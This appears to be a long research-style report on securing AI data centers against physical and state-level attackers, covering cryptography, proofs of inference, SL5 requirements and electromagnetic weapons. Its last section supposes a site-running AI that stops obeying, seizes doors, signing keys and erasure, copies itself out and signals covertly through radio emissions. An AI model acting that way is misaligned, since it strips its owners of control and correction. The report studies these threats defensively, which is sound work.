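The first premise is close to a definition. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the correctness of traditional software as relative to "a fixed and known machine model". *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves limits on what an AI agent's software can do, excludes side channels, timing and hardware behavior, and calls this a standard limitation of formal verification. But it matters which machine the model describes. The proof that a PIN device allows only ten guesses depends on the device in the thief's hands. The guarantee that ciphertext hides a message depends on the computer that made the key, so it can hold even if the thief owns the disk that stores the ciphertext.

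The evidence for the second premise is strong. Even the masking theorems, which allow for some leakage, give no guarantee against an attacker with unlimited probes. But a device can depart from the model slightly or severely, and frequent key changes can make a small leak harmless. If there is no limit on what a machine leaks or gets wrong, an attacker can learn anything it holds in plain form, and its results are not guaranteed to be correct unless someone else checks them.

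Whether an attacker can get physical access depends on who the attacker is. In *IOValve*, Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) concede that a sufficiently powerful hardware attack can break any guarantee of a trusted execution environment, but they exclude physical attacks from their threat model. They argue that a large cloud company would risk catastrophic damage to its business by attacking its customers, and that outside hackers can't touch the machines. Cameras and guards watch the few employees who work on site, and each of these employees can reach only one facility, while developers and administrators can reach the whole cloud.

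This argument is reasonable for an ordinary customer. It is weaker when a technician can reach only one facility but that facility holds the model a state wants to steal, and it doesn't apply when the attacker owns the hardware, as in TEE.fail. If an attacker does gain physical access, confidential computing loses its guarantee, as does any other protection that assumes nobody opens the case.

The premise about detection holds for passive attacks, which give the defender nothing to detect on the machine itself. With active attacks, the outcome depends on whether the defender reacts in time. Participants in the meeting that Hara and Nikova summarize pointed out that a fault can take effect before a voltage monitor reacts, so detection alone doesn't prevent it. A slow intrusion, such as drilling through a case, gives the defender much more time. If the defender always reacted too late, even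 a sealed module could not protect its keys.

### A key destroyed before the attacker arrives

Suppose a data center encrypts its disks under a random 256-bit key and overwrites every copy of the key an hour before a hostile army takes the building. Even with unlimited equipment and the ability to read every transistor, the army has only ciphertext and too many possible keys to try.

Once the key to encrypted data has been destroyed, complete control over the hardware doesn't help attackers read the data, because its secrecy no longer depends on how the hardware behaves. It still depends on the cipher, and nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut. It also depends on the key being unrecoverable. A forgotten backup or power traces recorded a week earlier would be enough to expose the data. The owner therefore has to destroy the key before anyone measures the hardware using it, which may be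 well before anyone breaks in.

This protects an archive that the owner is willing to lose. A working service needs its data, so the key has to exist somewhere.

### A site that holds only ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data while the customer keeps the key elsewhere. A scheme that van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan published in 2010 shows the idea with whole numbers. The key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, the customer picks random numbers q and r and calculates:

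c = pq + 2r + m

To decrypt c, the customer divides it by p and checks whether the remainder is odd. Suppose p is 1,001. The customer might encrypt one 1 as 5,012, which leaves a remainder of 7, and another as 8,013, which leaves 5. The server adds the two ciphertexts and gets 13,025. The remainder is 12, an even number, so the result decrypts to 0, the exclusive-or of the two bits. If the server multiplies them instead, the remainder is 7 × 5 = 35, which is odd and decrypts to 1, the AND of the two bits. These two operations are enough to build any computation, and the server never learns p. (Real keys are vastly larger.)

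The remainder grows with every multiplication. If the server squares the last result, the remainder should be 35² = 1,225. That exceeds 1,001, so it wraps around to 224, and the customer decrypts a wrong 0. The server has to refresh the ciphertext before this happens. It does so by bootstrapping, which in effect runs the decryption under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key.

Language-model systems use a different scheme, CKKS, which encrypts long lists of approximate numbers, but bootstrapping still takes most of the time. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, entirely under encryption on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Each new token took 544 seconds, of which about 395 went to 1,072 bootstraps of about 0.37 seconds each. Reading the prompt took another 4,630 seconds, so a reply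 of 100 tokens would take more than 16 hours.

Reading an encrypted prompt with a larger model has become much faster. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, reported 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt on one H100, using a model with 8 billion weights. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, such a short prompt takes roughly as long as an H100 needs to read 16 gigabytes of weights from its memory, about 5 milliseconds. TurboFHE on one H100 is therefore around 20,000 times slower than unencrypted inference.

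In return, the customer's prompt stays secret even if the server leaks everything. An attacker who records the server's current, images its registers or taps its memory will find only ciphertext. The attacker now has to target the customer's own computer, which decrypts the reply. A small device that decrypts a few replies a day is far easier to shield than a hall full of GPUs.

The model's weights get no such protection, because the server holds them in plain form in both Fan and colleagues' system and Kanpak and Unat's. The site therefore still holds secrets, though not the customer's. Correctness isn't protected either. Fan and colleagues assume the server follows the protocol, and one that doesn't could return the encryption of a different answer. Customers also have to be careful about who receives their decrypted results. CKKS results contain small errors that depend on the key, and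 Kanpak and Unat note that an attacker who receives decrypted results can use these errors to recover the key.

### Splitting a secret across sites

Masking splits a secret into shares on one chip, where a single probe may pick up all of them. An owner can instead put the shares in different buildings. In the method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is one point on the line. Take the secret 7 and the line 7 + 3x, keeping only remainders after division by 11. The three shares are:

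f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2, f(3) = 5

Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets corresponds to exactly one line through that point. This holds however much computing power the attacker has, and unlike encryption it doesn't rest on an unproved assumption about a cipher.

If an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of breaching each of three sites, the chance of breaching at least two is 2.8 percent. Independence is hard to achieve, because sites that buy the same flawed security module or employ the same maintenance company may all fail together.

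A patient challenger could also breach one site this year and another the next. The sites can defend against this by regularly adding shares of zero to their existing shares. Adding the line 5x, for example, changes the shares to 4, 1 and 9 but leaves the secret at 7. Someone who combines the old first share, 10, with the new second share, 1, gets 8 instead of 7. The challenger therefore has to breach two sites between refreshes.

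The secret becomes vulnerable again wherever the owner recombines the shares. The owner may reassemble a backup recovery key once a year in a guarded room, but model weights are reassembled in every GPU that runs the model.

Secure multiparty computation avoids this by computing on the shares directly. Each site can add its own shares locally, but the sites must exchange messages to multiply. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead to this communication. Fan and colleagues also note that security usually depends on the parties not colluding.

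At the meeting that Hara and Nikova summarize, Fatemeh Ganji described how implementations of these protocols on the sites' computers still leak information through timing, power and emissions, which the protocol proofs don't cover. Repeated runs can amplify the leak. If an attacker can listen at only one site, even a complete leak of its share should be harmless, but the protocol has to prevent any single machine from handling enough shares to reveal the secret.

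### A prover in enemy hands

A challenger who controls an entire data center could inject faults, swap chips and alter weights. A customer who sends the data center a question and has a small, trustworthy computer can still use a cryptographic proof of computation to check whether the answer is right. Encryption and secret sharing would not show this.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. It then sends a proof with each answer, and the customer's computer, the verifier, checks it without having the weights. Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, which verifies a large sum without adding it up. For a small example, let x and y each be 0 or 1, and let:

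g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy

The four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the prover reports a total of 11. The check goes as follows.

1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result, 2 + 7x. The verifier sets x to 0 and then to 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, for which the formula gives 37. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 11 + 15y. Setting y to 0 and 1 gives 11 and 26, which add up to 37.
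3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, for which this formula gives 71. It calculates g(5, 4) directly and also gets 71, so it accepts.

A prover who reports 12 has to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so they almost certainly differ at a random x, and the prover then has to defend another false number. With n variables the sum has 2ⁿ terms, but the verifier needs only n rounds and one value of g. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of this kind, which is why the method suits neural networks.

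Producing the proof takes the most computation. The table uses figures from *DiFR* (2025); Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*; and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The hardware, prompt lengths and security levels differ, so the table shows the trend only roughly.

| System | Model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2,646 s |
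| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | about 0.68 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.34 to 0.47 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 0.023 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 0.009 s |

A forger would need about 2¹⁰³, or 10³¹, attempts to get a false Sable proof accepted, and physical control of the data center doesn't improve those odds. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and costs 6.4 cents. Verifying the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

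Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. FlashProve handles a much larger model, though only about 16 billion of the model's weights are active for any one token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Its time per token looks better than it is, because by default each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only the token that comes next, which works out to about 9 seconds of proving per checked token.

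Xia and colleagues suggest that providers commit to every computation as it happens and prove a random sample later. A provider that spent 10 percent more on computing could prove about one reply in 500, if each proof took as much computing as Sable's. As with inspecting machines, a random sample would reveal widespread tampering but usually miss a single altered reply.

A valid proof also leaves a good deal open:

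- **The model may be bad.** Xia and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one, and the proof still verifies. A backdoor that was in the weights before the commitment passes too.
- **It may not be quite the usual model.** Proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the ordinary version 86.3 percent of the time.
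- **The reply may be incomplete.** Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone cut short as a valid shorter reply, whereas Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should.
- **The proof may leak.** Sable's proofs reveal some of the values inside the computation, and about 20,000 of them would give away a secret model's weights. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights.

The challenger in this example can still read every prompt, because the prover needs access to the data it computes on. The verifier is also a physical machine, so a challenger who reached it could reverse its final yes-or-no decision with a well-timed fault. Since checking takes only seconds on an ordinary processor, a cautious customer can repeat it on computers from different manufacturers, in different places.

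*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster check, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12, while an older full proof system took 388 seconds on the same 7-billion-weight model. But one path covers very little of the computation, so a small alteration elsewhere could go unnoticed.

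### A sealed box that erases itself

Suppose a server runs a secret model inside a perfect tamper-responding enclosure, which detects any breach immediately. The defender wins if the server detects the breach and erases the data before the intruder can get from the enclosure wall to the data. An H100 can write to its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it could overwrite all 80 gigabytes in about 24 milliseconds if it still had power. No drill could reach the data that quickly, so the defender can respond in time to an intruder who has to break in.

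An antenna outside the same enclosure can pick up emanations without breaching it, so listening never triggers erasure, and only the shielding limits what leaks. An intruder who wants the server to stop working only has to set off the sensors.

### Proving the hardware safe as well

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, hope to close the gap between what is proved and what the machine does by including the hardware in the proof. They propose that powerful AI should run only on chips that reject any code lacking a proof that it meets a safety specification. They argue that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

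They recognize that this requires physical security. Ideally, they want proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack. The device would have sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields, and precise rules for when to warn other devices or erase its data. They list this as an open problem. They also accept that an adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, and that self-erasing devices invite attacks meant to disable them.

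Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, which is one attraction of the plan. A checker for general mathematics can fit in 300 lines of Python, so the part that needs the most protection could be small. But the checker has to control the GPUs, and someone with access to a GPU's circuit board could try to bypass the checker or fake its approval. If each GPU enforces the rule itself, every GPU needs that protection.

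A proof applies only to systems that satisfy its axioms. If the axioms describe a chip that draws the same current for every calculation, a proof of secrecy can be valid even though the real chip leaks its key. The same limit applies when Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is also necessary. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable AI may find it.

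Critics had raised a broader version of this objection earlier. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe general AI is feasible. He argued that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and that a design simple enough to prove safe might need an impossible amount of computation. The first concern seems less pressing, since power analysis, glitches and lasers all work by textbook physics. Designers left that physics out of their models because including it would have made the proofs unmanageable.

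*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets the more modest goal of quantitative guarantees relative to an explicit model of the world. The model should cover every relevant effect and err on the side of caution where an exact description isn't feasible. For a chip, such a guarantee might state that an attacker with at most a million traces, at a signal-to-noise ratio below 0.01, has less than a one in a billion chance of finding the key. Engineers could test the assumptions behind the guarantee, but it would no longer apply if someone built a probe good enough to raise the ratio above that limit.

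AI systems that write machine-checked proofs are making logical guarantees easier to obtain, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that they will bring formal verification to much more infrastructure. But these proofs don't change what a chip emits or how it responds to a laser.

### What survives for secrecy, correctness and availability

*Secrecy* survives for data that the attacked site never holds in plain form. In practice, this covers encrypted archives, backup keys split across sites, and prompts from customers who can tolerate a slowdown of many thousandfold. It doesn't yet cover the weights of a large model in use, because accelerators need them in plain form to run at a useful speed. The owner can only limit how fast the weights leak and how long an intruder has, and both limits depend on physical protection.

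*Correctness* survives physical access better, because an honest verifier can reject practically any wrong result, even if the challenger completely controls the machine that produced it. But rejecting a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one, and the check comes too late if someone has already acted on the answer. Proofs have an overhead of about 50 times, so they suit important decisions and random samples better than all of a data center's traffic.

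No logical guarantee can ensure *availability* at a site the challenger can reach, because the challenger can cut the power. Other sites can take over, and proofs of computation reduce the number that have to survive. Customers who compare answers from three sites and trust the majority need two sites to stay honest, but they need only one if each site proves its answers. If each site has an independent 10 percent chance of being lost, proofs reduce the chance of failure from 2.8 percent to 0.1 percent.

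## An AI data center against a well-resourced attacker

How strictly an owner must limit leaks from a running model, and the time an intruder can spend near it, depends on the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues define Security Level 5 (SL5) by an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The operation lasts for years, has a budget of up to $1 billion, and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The SL5 label comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a US research institute, on protecting model weights.

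An attacker on this scale has the staff and money for nearly every attack that researchers have published. Roche spent about two years on EUCLEAK, and 1,000 people working for three years could complete 1,500 projects of that length. AI racks cost about $4 million each at the prices MIRI used, so ten practice racks would cost 4 percent of the budget.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider an AI company that is close to automating its own research. They argue that at that stage, a model's value comes more from the research it does inside the company than from serving customers. Such a company could accept limits on outside connections that would make a public chatbot unworkable.

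### Stealing, altering and disabling

An attacker who wants to steal a model needs a way to get data out. One who wants to alter it, for example by adding a backdoor, needs a way in and has to go unnoticed until people use the altered model. An attacker who wants to disable the data center may not need a way in or a way to get data out, and may not care about being noticed.

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that they were still offline. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon's admission that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. Customers with copies elsewhere were better off, but each extra copy of a secret model, like each extra copy of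 a backup key, gives thieves another target.

### What the SL5 draft requires

The draft, published in March 2026, requires shielded rooms, normally windowless, for the whole SL5 network and allows no connection to outside networks. People enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors. Only staff with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Motion sensors cover the rooms. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes, or within 15 if staff lock the secrets in approved containers, but this is hardly possible with a running server. Dedicated equipment conditions the power supply to keep outsiders from reading the machines' activity off the power line.

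The machines that use the most sensitive models belong to a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network inside a single facility, and run only software that staff have tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues want the enclave's shielded racks to provide 100 dB of attenuation down to 1 kilohertz, which is more than the NSA specification they cite requires for magnetic fields. They list how much attenuation the racks need as an open question.

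Hardware also caps how fast data can leave an enclave, so even an undetected thief can't get the weights out in a useful time. Larger transfers must go on encrypted storage devices, which may rule out training one model across several sites. The draft leaves the size of the cap to each organization. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte would take 93 days, but the connection could still carry about 59,000 tokens a second at 17 bits each, which is plenty for a research staff.

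The cap is harder to apply to a mass-market service. MIRI estimates that serving customers from a group of eight racks takes single-digit gigabits per second, and at 5 gigabits per second an attacker could send out a terabyte in 27 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its replies before they leave the enclave. Another option is to send out only high-level plans for experiments and have weaker models outside the enclave carry them out.

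The draft also calls for accelerators that detect tampering around their compute cores and memory, where data must be unencrypted during a calculation. The accelerators should encrypt traffic between chips, run only signed code and deny the host computer access to their memory.

On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checking depend on a trusted execution environment in the CPU, the kind of protection that TEE.fail defeated. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. Chipmakers need years to add protections against these attacks, so buyers have to ask for them before the design is finished.

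The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the draft, wants AI companies to have the option of reaching this level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks can be thorough enough without government help. They also question how much assurance a company provides by certifying its own rooms, which the draft allows.

### A data center designed like a factory

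RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a site that runs finished models but doesn't train them. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. An optical diode, for example, has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Formal proofs cover the protocols that move data between the parts.

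A data diode controls only the direction of data flow. A model that answers questions needs one path in and another out, and the outgoing path could carry weights instead of answers, so it still needs a bandwidth limit or a check on its contents.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) arrived at similar choices by starting with the losses they wanted to prevent, then removing every step and feature that the job didn't need. They settled on custom equipment with fixed software and no networking, few people on site, and tight limits on what anyone can bring in. Users have to tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young see limited potential in the usual approach of adding security controls to a general-purpose data center.

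RAND says engineers could build its design today with proven technology, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as next steps, so nobody has yet tested that claim on a complete site. Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule out many commercial uses. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software also makes flaws discovered after installation harder to repair.

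### How data centers run today

Ordinary data centers are far from either design. In colocation, several companies rent racks in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. According to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026), colocation facilities make up more than 90 percent of public data centers but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. Chinese and American companies rent space in the same buildings, and landlords rarely disclose who the other tenants are. Short-term contractors often do the maintenance. A tenant or technician could plant a receiver or replace a part without breaking in.

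Shah and Feldman describe an opportunity for this kind of theft and don't cite a known case. But the published radio attacks on AI chips worked best within about a meter, and an attacker who rents a neighboring rack can keep equipment that close for as long as they rent it.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on input from 21 experts and concludes that AI data centers are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation, and operators still depend on some parts made in China. IAPS thinks AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, although secret designs make this hard for independent researchers to check.

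US policy has been inconsistent. According to Shah and Feldman, two Biden-era rules are effectively dead: one that would have made cloud providers verify their customers, and one that restricted where companies could store model weights. In early 2026, the Commerce Department also shelved a restriction on Chinese equipment for US data centers. Other agencies have gone further. For example, the Federal Communications Commission has added equipment to its list of restricted products, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

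An official standard is still at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to a separate effort, so it doesn't yet deal with most physical attacks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing standards outside classified settings rarely recommend sufficient control of emanations.

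### One intrusion, layer by layer

An attacker who wants the weights of a model at a site that fully meets the SL5 draft would take the least risk by listening from outside. Moving the antenna from 1 meter, as in the *Kraken* experiment, to 100 meters weakens the signal by 40 dB in free space. Distance alone might not stop an attacker with better antennas and years to average recordings.

The shield adds far more, another 100 dB. To make up for that by averaging alone, the challenger would need 10 billion times as many recordings. *Kraken* used 2 million, so the total would be 2 × 10¹⁶. At a million recordings per second, collecting them would take more than 600 years. If worn door seals weakened the shield by 15 dB, the time would drop to about 20 years.

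The challenger therefore needs somebody inside. A bribed employee has to get equipment past the entrance and use it in front of a colleague, so the challenger has to recruit two people who work together. Suppose two of the 50 people with the highest clearance are spies. If the site assigns partners at random, the spies are one of 1,225 possible pairs. With ten pairs on duty each day, they would work together about once every four months, and a challenger with years available can wait for that day. Requiring a colleague to be present adds much less protection if employees can choose their own shifts.

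A raid by force would fail mainly because the raiders would run out of time. Guards should arrive within 5 minutes, while WireTap took up to 45 minutes to extract a key from a server that the researchers had already prepared. Raiders could still carry off a server before the guards came. But if sensors detect the raid and the site erases its keys, the stolen disks contain only ciphertext, and unpowered memory soon loses its contents. The site needs both measures, because the sensors trigger the erasure, and without erasure the raiders could leave with the keys intact before the guards arrived.

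An altered part avoids several of these layers. A power supply with a hidden recorder can pass the guards in an ordinary delivery and be installed inside the shield, close to the accelerators. Random inspections will probably miss a single one. Its recordings still have to get out through the shield, the power filters or the capped network link. A 32-byte key may be small enough to get through, so the owner must ensure that a key from one machine can't decrypt anything the challenger could obtain elsewhere, such as a storage device in transit.

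The layers of defense are not independent, because a corrupt security manager could approve the altered part, arrange the shifts and explain away the alarm. Five layers that each stop nine attempts out of ten could therefore let through more than the one attempt in 100,000 expected if they were independent.

An attacker may be able to alter the model without entering the building, because training requires large amounts of outside data. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding incoming data in a separate area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing anything suspicious. They concede that even the best available screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker.

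### Rehearsal and control of the ground

An attacker can buy the same accelerators, rehearse in private and approach the site only once an attack works. Manufacturers can't patch a flaw in the silicon, so one discovery may apply to every chip of that model. But the attacker can't buy a copy of the site, with its sensor settings, staff schedules and weak points in the shielding. MIRI suggests announcing that the sensors exceed a certain sensitivity without revealing by how much.

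Custom hardware, which Comer and Young favor, would make it harder for the attacker to get chips to practice on, but it would also keep those chips from friendly researchers. Without a public contest like Raspberry Pi's, flaws in a secret chip might go unfixed for years.

The owner can also replace hardware regularly. If an attack on a new accelerator takes two years to develop and the owner replaces accelerators every three years, the attacker has one year to use it. Replacement doesn't help if the next generation has the same flaw, and one flaw stayed in Infineon's products for 14 years.

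Constant monitoring is another advantage, but stopping the machines in response to an alarm is expensive. A site with 1,000 racks at $4 million each, replaced after four years, loses about $114,000 in value every hour, whether or not the machines are working. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an intrusion. After many false alarms, a manager may be reluctant to stop the machines for the next one.

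### Electromagnetic pulses and microwaves

A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse over a large area. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, puts the peak field on the ground at 50,000 volts per meter. A field that strong induces 500 volts in a conductor one centimeter long, which can destroy small components connected to it.

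A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 dB of shielding, which reduces the field tenfold and the induced voltage from 500 volts to 50. A rack enclosure that provided 100 dB at the pulse's frequencies would reduce the 500 volts to 5 millivolts. The chips could therefore survive while the site lost power. Long cables pick up much more energy than short ones, and a slower part of the pulse can damage the electricity grid. The site would need surge protection on every cable that enters it, as well as its own power supply.

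A high-power microwave weapon can direct a strong field at a single building without a nuclear explosion. For a transmitter with peak power P and an antenna that concentrates it by a factor of G, the field at distance d in free space is:

E = √(30PG)/d

With a peak power of 1 gigawatt and an antenna gain (G) of 1,000, the field is about 5,500 volts per meter at 1 kilometer and 55,000 at 100 meters. Keeping the transmitter ten times farther away therefore gives as much protection as the metal-sided building. Microwaves have wavelengths of centimeters, so they get through gaps that block most of a longer wave, and an open door or a damaged vent can let in enough to affect the equipment. A well-maintained shield against eavesdropping also weakens incoming microwaves, because metal blocks radio waves in both directions.

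In a RAND paper, Vermeer considered whether the United States could use electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. Each explosion would produce close to the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. More powerful weapons would help little, because the field levels off near its peak.

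The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover. They could cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear states might mistake them for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that the explosions may not be viable, and that cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region would be better when the targets are known. After a brief look, Vermeer sets microwave weapons aside because they would be hard to use worldwide, but that objection doesn't apply to an attack on one site.

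Shielding does not protect against a loss of power or cooling. Suppose a 130-kilowatt rack contains a metric ton of parts, and each kilogram takes half a kilojoule to warm by 1 °C. If the cooling stopped and the rack kept running, it would become 50 °C hotter in a little over three minutes. In practice the rack would shut itself down first, but that shutdown would still achieve the attacker's goal.

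### When an AI runs the site

A trustworthy operator could use an AI system to keep out thieves. The system could watch every camera and sensor without getting tired, compare an alarm with the site's other records and respond in seconds. If it replaced some of the staff, an attacker would have fewer employees to bribe or blackmail. But an input that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive the others too, whereas human guards don't all make the same mistake at once. Thiergart and colleagues warn of inputs designed to compromise the language models that review code.

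The site would still depend on repairs. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware fails daily in large AI data centers, sometimes hourly. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted about eight times a day. If each interruption had permanently disabled a server with eight GPUs and nobody had replaced any, half the cluster would have been gone in about six months. Most real failures are less serious, so the decline would be slower. Robots could do the repairs, but they also need maintenance and spare parts, and every delivery could bring in altered hardware.

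Suppose the AI stops following instructions and its owners want to regain control. If it controls the doors, cameras and key erasure, the owners must get past their own defenses. The shield makes it harder for them to observe what the machines are doing. If the AI controls the signing keys, it can keep the owners' software from running, and it can erase the data if anyone opens a rack.

The owners may still control the power lines, fuel deliveries and supply of new chips. A 100-megawatt site running on diesel would burn about 600,000 liters a day, or about 20 large truckloads, assuming each liter yields about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity. An AI with its own power plant and repair robots could hold out much longer, but it would eventually need new chips.

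A siege works only if the AI hasn't already copied itself elsewhere. The cap on outbound data helps prevent this, provided the AI can't change it, because sending the weights out takes just as long for the model as for a spy. Thiergart and colleagues treat a disobedient AI as a kind of insider threat and expect most of the same defenses to apply, though their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to it. They note that an advanced model might vary its hardware's radio emissions to communicate covertly, which is another reason to shield the racks.

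A rival AI attacking from outside might do the work of many of the challenger's 1,000 experts, such as analyzing traces or searching for flaws in chips. It would still need robots or human accomplices to put a probe next to a chip. An SL5 threat model based on numbers of people and years may therefore underestimate how quickly such an AI could prepare, but its estimate of the physical work is more reliable.

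From outside, it may be hard to tell whether intruders have taken over a site or its AI has stopped obeying. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants in a crisis exercise favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Erasing the keys might be right if thieves are inside, but it could destroy evidence the owners need to understand a disobedient model.

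Making a site harder for an enemy to disable may also make it harder for its owners to shut down. A manual power switch outside the AI's control would help the owners, but a saboteur could use it too. That risk is easier to accept if users already expect interruptions, as in Comer and Young's design, because an unnecessary shutdown then does less harm.
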